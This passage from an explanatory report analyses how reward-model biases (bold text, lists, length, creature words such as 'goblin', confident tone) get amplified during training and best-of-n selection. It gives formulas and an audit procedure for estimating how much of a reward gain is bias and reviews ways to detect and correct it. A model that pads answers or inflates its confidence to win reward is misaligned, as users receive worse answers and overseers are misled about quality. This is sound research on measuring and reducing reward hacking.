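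| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The doses range from about 100 to about 500 biased pairs. So few were enough probably in part because the researchers had removed every other example of the format, which left nothing in the data to contradict the biased pairs. The table reports win rates, not the size of the bonus in points.

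Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that preferred bold text in 83% of test pairs. Under best-of-n, with n up to 256, bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%. They didn't calculate the bias share, but we can estimate it roughly from this rise. In the normal model, selection raises a feature by m(n) times its spread times its correlation with the score. The spread here is 49.5 percentage points and m(256) is about 2.8, so a rise of 9.1 points implies a correlation of 0.07. If bold text is independent of quality, the bias share is the square of that correlation, or about 0.4%.

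This estimate is somewhat low, because some prompts call for bold text more than others and only the variation among answers to the same prompt counts. But even if three quarters of the variance lies between prompts, the bias share is still under 2%. A reward model can therefore give the bold answer a higher score in most otherwise identical pairs while bold text contributes almost nothing to the gain from best-of-n, because other differences between answers affect the score far more.

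The researchers compared three training methods, two of them versions of DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), on a model that rarely used bold text. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, which here were the best and worst of five according to the biased reward model. The offline version drew all the answers from the original model. The iterative version, the three-round training already mentioned, used the same total number of prompts but drew new answers from the updated model in each round. The third method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), is a reinforcement learning method that scores new answers throughout training.

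| Model | Bold text | Lists | Length-corrected win rate | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6 |

Comparing iterative with offline DPO tests whether training on fresh answers carries a bias further than choosing among a fixed model's answers. The prevalence of bold text strongly supports the prediction that it does. After its first round, which used a third of the prompts, iterative DPO had already reached about the same level of bias as offline DPO reached with all of them. However, the iterative runs also reset the reference model each round, which weakens the KL penalty, so fresh answers weren't the only difference.

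The reward model favoured bold text in 83% of test pairs and lists in 80%. Despite these similar win rates, iterative DPO raised the log-odds of bold text by 4.6 and those of lists by only 1.2. If the training had reached the KL optimum and both formats were independent of quality, the bonus for bold text would be nearly four times the bonus for lists.

It is uncertain how much of the change came from the planted bias, because the online comparison has no run with the reward model that wasn't deliberately biased. Zhang and colleagues do list two models that other groups had trained from the same starting point, using reward models with no planted bias. One used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any model trained with the planted bias, and the other in 7.9%. The second model, trained with PPO, scored 74.1 in school mathematics, so the drop to 73.6 in Zhang and colleagues' own PPO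 run probably wasn't caused by the planted bias.

The researchers also applied offline DPO to a chat model that already used a lot of bold text and lists. All four reward models they tried made both formats more common. This included the one without added biased pairs, even though the formatted examples had been removed from its training data.

### The word "goblin"

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a bias that the company introduced by accident. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI traced the increase to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward meant to encourage that personality also gave higher scores to metaphors about creatures.

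The investigators found the connection by comparing answers to the same problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher. This comparison resembles an edited-pair test but is weaker, because the answers could also differ in other ways. For example, a playful answer is more likely to mention a goblin and may deserve a higher score for its playfulness.

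Answers in the Nerdy style made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 80 times as common per response in that style as elsewhere. Some of that difference came from the style's instruction, which asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness.

During training, the words also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instruction, by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the instruction. The additive model alone doesn't predict this, but shared parameters do. If an update adds the same amount to the log-odds of a rare word in both conditions, the word's rate grows by the same factor in both. Best-of-n can't produce this effect, because choosing among answers to one prompt doesn't change the answers to other prompts.

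OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some of the model's answers became examples for later supervised training, which made the words still more common. A search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentioning other creatures, such as raccoons, trolls and pigeons, had become a habit too. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to discourage the words.

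The account gives only the direction of the bias and relative changes in prevalence. It omits the size of the bonus, the spread of the other parts of the reward, and the share of answers that contained the word. A 175% rise could take a word from one answer in a million to fewer than three in a million. OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high", so the case isn't evidence that a small bonus is enough. The account also doesn't report whether the answers got better or worse in other respects, so the bias share is unknown.

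### How much of the reward gain came from length?

Singhal and colleagues asked in 2023 how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three tasks. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on general questions (WebGPT), from 203 to 257 on technical questions (Stack) and from 59 to 94 in conversations (RLCD).

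To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide. They measured how much the reward had risen within each bin and averaged the results. Any gain in overall reward beyond this average came from the shift towards longer answers. They repeated the experiment with a KL penalty three times as strong.

The normal model predicts the share of the reward gain that is due to length. Let c be the correlation between length and reward, and β the strength of the KL penalty. Training raises the mean reward by σ_S²/β and the mean length by cσ_Sσ_F/β. Among the original answers, reward rises by cσ_S/σ_F points per token, so the extra length accounts for c²σ_S²/β points of the gain. The share due to length is therefore c², whatever the strength of the penalty. The table compares the shares that Singhal and colleagues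 found with those predicted from the correlations they measured among answers to the same prompt.

| Task | Correlation of length and reward | Predicted share | Measured share | Measured share, stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 52% | 98% | 85% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 30% | 47% | 44% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 45% | 73% | 81% |

The tasks follow the predicted order under the ordinary penalty. The measured shares also change fairly little with the strength of the penalty, even though the stronger penalty cut the total gain in reward on WebGPT from 0.82 to 0.20. But every measured share is about one and a half to two times the prediction. Training seems to have moved towards length more than the normal model predicts, as one would expect if writing longer is a general habit that raises the reward on many prompts at once.

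The comparison is rough, however. On WebGPT and Stack, the trained model's answers were so much longer than the original model's that few bins contained both, so the 98% figure is based on a small overlap. The bins also mix answers to different prompts, while the correlations compare answers to the same prompt. On Stack, the original answers were already close to the maximum length, which limited how much length could contribute.

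These shares also include more than bias, because the method attributes to length the effect of everything that tends to accompany it, including useful detail. If longer answers were better on average, part of each share is due to quality.

A second experiment replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, which was highest at a fixed target length. Language models simulating human raters then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. The model trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, against 58%, 58% and 63% for the model trained on the full reward. The raters may also favour length, so these win rates don't establish that quality improved.

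Length can't explain all of those wins, though. When the researchers drew eight answers from the original model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those of the model trained on length. Training on length evidently changed something else. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, which pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

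No one appears to have measured the same share in 2025 or 2026, and *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) still cites the work of Singhal and colleagues as the cleanest precedent. The old percentages probably don't apply to many newer reward models. Fein and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.10 between length and reward in the reward models they studied. At that correlation, the normal model predicts a share of about 1%.

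Some runs still show strong length effects. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO with a length-biased reward doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while a corrected run improved benchmark scores as much or more with almost no extra length. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a correction made answers about 30% shorter and kept 98 to 102% of the quality gain. Much of the extra length in such runs was therefore unnecessary for quality, but neither result shows what fraction of the reward came from it. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens under a fixed reward that used length as a feature, and from 553 to 648 when the researchers kept refitting the reward during training. The paper assesses answer quality separately, with win rates, so these figures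 show how much length changed, not how much of the reward gain came from length.

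## How can the crossover be estimated, and what moves it?

During training, the marginal crossover comes when the bias ratio r = bσ_F/σ_Q reaches 1, where b is the bias weight, σ_F is the spread of the feature and σ_Q is the spread of quality. A developer can estimate how close training is to the crossover by measuring these three quantities. Training changes both spreads, so they need to be measured more than once.

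### Measuring the three terms

1. **Spread of the feature.** Take a few hundred prompts of the kind the model will face and draw at least eight answers to each, with the same sampling settings as the real run. Measure the feature in every answer, subtract the average for that prompt, and compute the standard deviation of what remains. If average length varies between prompts by 200 words and answers to the same prompt vary by 80, skipping the subtraction gives a spread of 215 words and makes r 2.7 times too large.

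2. **Bias weight.** Edit some of these answers to change only the feature, as described earlier, and divide the average change in score by the average size of the edit.

3. **Spread of quality.** Ask a more trusted measure, such as expert raters, to grade the same answers. Their scale may differ from the judge's, and they make mistakes too. Two independent grades per answer, T₁ and T₂, solve both problems:

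 σ_Q = Cov(S − bF, T₁) / √Cov(T₁, T₂),

 with the covariances taken among answers to the same prompt. If a grade equals aQ plus an error, the numerator is aσ_Q² and the denominator is aσ_Q, so the raters' scale cancels. The errors in the two grades must be independent of each other and of the judge's errors.

4. **Bias share.** Compute r and then r²/(1 + r²). If the feature correlates with quality, use the longer formula with ρ.

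A developer who has drawn 256 answers per prompt can estimate the bias share without the formula or its assumption of normal distributions. They can pick winners from random subsets of 16, 32 or 64 answers, measure how much longer the winners are than average, multiply that extra length by b, and divide by the rise in score. The same calculation works between two training checkpoints. If the mean score has risen by 0.10 points and answers have grown by 15 words, at 0.004 points per word, length accounts for 0.06 points, or 60% of the latest gain.

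### One audit, start to finish

A judge adds 0.004 points per word. Before training, answers to the same prompt vary by 80 words in length and by 0.8 points in quality. The length bonus therefore has a spread of 0.32 points, so r is 0.4 and the bias share is 14%.

The developer repeats the audit later in training. The judge is the same and length still varies by 80 words, but most answers are now good, so quality varies by only 0.3 points. This raises r to 1.07 and length's share to 53%. That figure is the marginal share, meaning length's share of the score gain from further selection at this point. If the mean score has risen by 3 points since the start and answers have grown by 120 words, length accounts for only 16% of the total gain.

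The judge's accuracy on the model's own answers has also fallen, though its accuracy on a fixed benchmark would be unchanged. Without noise, the judge misorders 12% of pairs of the model's answers at r = 0.4 and 26% at r = 1.07.

The developer could have predicted the crossover. With b and the spread of length fixed, r reaches 1 when the spread of quality falls to 0.32 points. If an audit at step 200 had found a quality spread of 0.5 points, and that spread kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, it would reach 0.32 near step 390. If the spread of length had also grown to 100 words, the threshold would be 0.4 points and the crossover would come near step 295.

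Suppose the developer edits 200 answers by 150 words each, and stray edits and noise give the score changes a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 95% interval for b then runs from about 0.0033 to 0.0047 points per word, which puts the bias share at the first audit between 10% and 18%. The share depends on the square of b, so its relative error is almost twice that of b.

An average over prompts can also hide large differences between them. Suppose quality varies by only 0.1 points on half of the prompts and by 1.13 points on the other half. The average variance is the same as with a spread of 0.8 points everywhere, so the overall share is still 14%, but it is 91% on the first half and 7% on the second. Training with GRPO raises the overall share to 26%, because dividing by each group's spread gives the first half more weight.

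### What the audit misses

Errors in the quality measure matter most late in training. Suppose the true spread of quality is 0.3 points, but the developer estimates it from single grades, each with an error of 0.4 points. The measured spread is then 0.5 points, so r seems to be 0.64 and the share 29%, when the true share is 53%. Grading twice corrects for random errors but not for a bias that the raters share with the judge. If the raters also like padding, they count some of it as quality.

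The audit also covers only the features that the developer thought to measure. Comparing the total score gain with the sum of its measured parts can reveal a missing feature. Suppose the mean score rises by 0.5 points between two checkpoints, with 0.2 points due to longer answers and 0.1 due to a quality gain on the trusted measure. The remaining 0.2 points come from an unknown feature or from errors in the estimates. Such a gap can justify looking for another feature, though it doesn't identify which one.

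A feature that the model doesn't yet produce has no spread, so its r is zero no matter how much the judge would reward it. Testing the judge on edited answers is the only way to find such a bias before it shows up in training, and someone first has to guess what to edit.

### How well do automated searches find unknown biases?

Language models can help guess which features a judge is biased toward. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search that needs only answers and their scores. A language model reads several answers to a prompt and their scores, then proposes features that the high-scoring answers share. Other language models add each feature to real answers or remove it, and the average difference in score estimates b for a yes-or-no feature. The search keeps the features that the reward model rewards most and that a stronger judge,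 Claude Sonnet 4.5, favors least. It then generates variations on those features and repeats the test.

The researchers ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time, using prompts on 20 topics. The search produced 17 candidate biases, all from 7 of the topics. On new prompts, 10 of the 17 passed a strict significance test for both the reward model's preference for the biased feature and Claude's preference against it.

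The search found by accident that the reward model gave higher scores to answers about politics when they had triple spaces between words. A typo in one sampled answer led to the hypothesis that the model rewarded spelling mistakes. It didn't, but a variation on the idea, extra spacing, raised the score. Repeated variation can therefore find features that are absent from the original answers. Another candidate, quotations falsely attributed to officials, led the researchers to test invented details about fictitious events. These raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although Claude preferred the version with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs.

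To find out what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases towards three features: opening with a word such as "Sure", section headers and lists. They tested only the first stage, in which the language model proposes features. The model could still propose the right feature when random noise was much larger than the bonus. How often the feature appeared mattered more than the noise. Detection worked best when many answers had the feature and many didn't, and it worked poorly when nearly all or nearly none did, though the detection rates are rough because each condition had only ten trials. A yes-or-no feature has its largest spread at 50% prevalence, so the search is best at finding biases that already have a large r and is more likely to miss rare features that training can spread later.

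The biases it finds aren't necessarily the ones that matter for training. If a feature adds 2.5 points to an answer's score, the spread of that bonus is 1.25 points when half of the answers have the feature, but only 0.025 points when one in 10,000 does. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained against the judge may never learn a bias towards text it rarely writes. Multiplying each bias's strength by the feature's spread in the model's own answers would be a better way to decide which biases to fix first.

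Other searches have also had some success, but nobody has a complete list of a real judge's biases, so the fraction each search finds is unknown. *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for biases in prompted judges and uses the results to build a harder benchmark, on which even powerful judges make many errors. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six candidate biases from only 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including preferences for redundant elaboration and for polished or prestigious language. Fine-tuning on data built from such findings improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks, which is evidence that at least some of the candidates were real.

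### Which term does each remedy change?

The table starts from the later audit, in which r is 1.07. Its last column gives r²/b, the number of extra words that come with each further point of quality.

| Change | Term it affects | r | Marginal bias share | Extra words per point of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.07 | 53% | 284 |
| Halve the judge's bonus to 0.002 points per word | b | 0.53 | 22% | 142 |
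| Halve the spread of length to 40 words | σ_F | 0.53 | 22% | 71 |
| Use prompts on which quality varies by 0.6 points | σ_Q | 0.53 | 22% | 71 |
| Draw half as many samples | none | 1.07 | 53% | 284 |
| Double the KL penalty | none | 1.07 | 53% | 284 |

A developer can reduce the bias weight b by retraining the judge, subtracting an estimated bonus from its scores, or editing its internal weights. Halving b results in the same bias share as halving the spread of length, but it removes fewer of the extra words.

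The developer can **reduce variation in the feature** by asking for answers of about 200 words or comparing only answers of similar length. For a yes-or-no feature, r is zero whether every answer has it or none does, so asking for a heading every time works as well as forbidding headings. Formatting is even easier to control, because a program can strip it before the judge sees the answer. None of this changes the judge, so its bias will affect selection again if the answers begin to vary.

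In the example with two kinds of prompt, keeping only the half on which quality varies more cuts the overall share from 14% to 7%. The developer should choose these prompts with the trusted measure, because the judge's scores can vary even where quality barely does. On the prompts where quality varies by 0.1 points, the scores vary by 0.34 points, nearly all of it from length. Dropping the groups in which every attempt failed, as Wang did with the household tasks, is an extreme case of this remedy.

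**Drawing fewer samples or stopping earlier** lowers the bonus's overall share only if quality is nearing its limit, because the gains given up would then have been mostly bonus. When to stop depends on how much harm the padding does. Each further point of quality came with 40 extra words in the first audit, which few readers would mind, but with 284 in the later one.

A stronger KL penalty limits gains in quality and length alike, so near a quality ceiling it works much like stopping earlier. It can't make the judge score a better answer above a longer one.

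### Editing the judge to reduce its biases

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces b without retraining the judge. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, and its last layer, the reward head, scores the answer with a weighted sum of them. The method changes only these weights.

It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each, the researchers train a small network to produce a number that tracks the attribute. They then find the direction in the judge's internal representation that varies with this number, and remove some of the weight the reward head gives it. Removing all of that weight makes the score uncorrelated with the number across the training answers. The researchers remove the amount that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out preference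 pairs by at most two percentage points.

For a new set of answers, the method selects which attributes to correct by ranking them on how strongly the score varies with each one and how much each edit would change the scores. This requires the answers and their scores, but not labels of which answers are better. In 89% of trials, a sample of 100 pairs ranked the same attribute first as the full set did. Like r, the ranking depends on the answers as well as the judge. With the same reward model, the method ranked sycophancy first on one benchmark and length first on another.

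The researchers used best-of-n to compare the original RM-Mistral-7B judge with the edited version, which combines several corrections. Both versions chose from the same sampled answers, which came from two small models. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of each winning answer from 1 to 10 and decided whether it was needlessly verbose. Each cell gives the average quality, the percentage of verbose answers and the average number of words.

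| Model and judge | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 4.84, 65%, 246 | 4.82, 64%, 253 | 4.96, 65%, 265 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited | 4.97, 55%, 221 | 4.85, 55%, 220 | 4.97, 59%, 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 4.16, 70%, 263 | 4.54, 72%, 263 | 4.43, 74%, 267 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited | 4.39, 57%, 225 | 4.58, 57%, 218 | 4.49, 62%, 225 |

The edited judge chose answers that were 25 to 45 words shorter and less often verbose, and their quality was at least as high in every comparison. The quality differences are small and reported without margins of error, so they suggest only that removing the extra words did not noticeably lower quality.

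The normal model predicts that the length gap between the two judges' choices grows in proportion to m(n). For Qwen3-4B, a gap of 25 words at n = 16 should become 33 words at n = 64 and 40 at n = 256. The measured gaps were 33 and 37. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gap should have grown from 38 words to 50 and then 61, but it was 45 and then 42. The normal formula therefore fits Qwen3-4B well but overstates the effect of more samples for Llama-3.2-3B. The bias share can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include the judge's scores or its bonus per word.

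Liu and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO for 80 rounds and evaluated them on 100 new prompts. Under the original judge, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words and their quality rose from 4.24 to 4.29. Under the edited judge, they grew to only 285 words and their quality rose to 4.53. The difference in final quality could be chance with 100 prompts, but the edited judge also reduced the share of verbose answers from 74% to 58%. For Llama-3.2-3B, final quality was almost equal under the two judges (4.02 and 4.01), while the share of verbose answers fell from 70% to 55%.

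The benchmark results are harder to interpret, though they look more impressive. On 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, average accuracy across five reward models rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on that test, so a gain could also come from overcorrection. The best-of-n and training results are better evidence because they measure what the edited judge selects.

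The method can correct only the attributes on its list. *RewardExplainer* identified prestigious language as a possible bias of the same reward model, but none of the seven edits targets it directly.

### When a correction strengthens another bias

Features often correlate, so changing the weight on one can also change how much training favours another. Suppose the judge rewards length with weight b and a confident tone, G, with weight g, and the developer subtracts a penalty of c points per word. In the normal model, training shifts average confidence in proportion to its covariance with the corrected score:

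gσ_G² + (b − c) Cov(F, G).

If confident answers tend to be shorter, perhaps because they leave out caveats, the covariance is negative and a larger c increases the shift. For example, if both features are measured in standard deviations, with b = 0.3, g = 0.1 and a correlation of −0.5, the expression is −0.05 without a penalty, so training makes answers slightly less confident. A penalty that exactly cancels the length bonus raises it to +0.1, and one twice as large raises it to +0.25, although the judge's weight on confidence hasn't changed.

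*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a training experiment with this outcome. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs per setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also predicted less well whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

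Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. The researchers attribute it to pressure moving from length to confidence, because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Some of the accuracy may have been lost simply because shorter answers leave less room to work through a question. The penalty was also a fixed amount, not an estimate of the judge's length bonus, so it may have been much larger than the bias it was meant to cancel.

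Subtracting an estimated bonus doesn't always remove the bias or improve the answers. The paper retested the length correction by Huang and colleagues, which subtracts an estimated length term from each score, under best-of-n. On AlpacaEval, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four of the most recent reward models then favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the new correlation was stronger than the original. Quality, measured by length-corrected win rate, fell in two of the tested cases and rose in two others. On school mathematics, accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case.

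The difference between pooled and same-prompt correlations can explain a result like this. Suppose the judge adds 0.001 points per word among answers to the same prompt, but long answers tend to come from prompts where all answers score high. The pooled estimate might then be 0.004 points per word. Subtracting it leaves a bias of −0.003 points per word within each prompt, three times as strong as the original and in the opposite direction. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correction would multiply r² by nine.

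The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction works. Different starting models can produce a real improvement, an improvement with side effects, a shift to another bias or a loss of quality, even when the judge, the correction and the test answers stay the same. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. Twelve of them measured an improvement after selection or training but didn't track a stated set of other features.

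The remedy is to run best-of-n or a short training run with the corrected judge, ideally on two unrelated models, and to measure quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy. The developer should also compare the spread of scores before and after the correction. If the correction halves all score differences, training with the same KL penalty behaves as if the penalty had doubled, and padding may drop only because the model has moved less from its starting point. If quality falls, the paper recommends trying the correction at partial strength. If a lower strength improves quality, the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality, and some of what the developer subtracted as bias belonged in Q.
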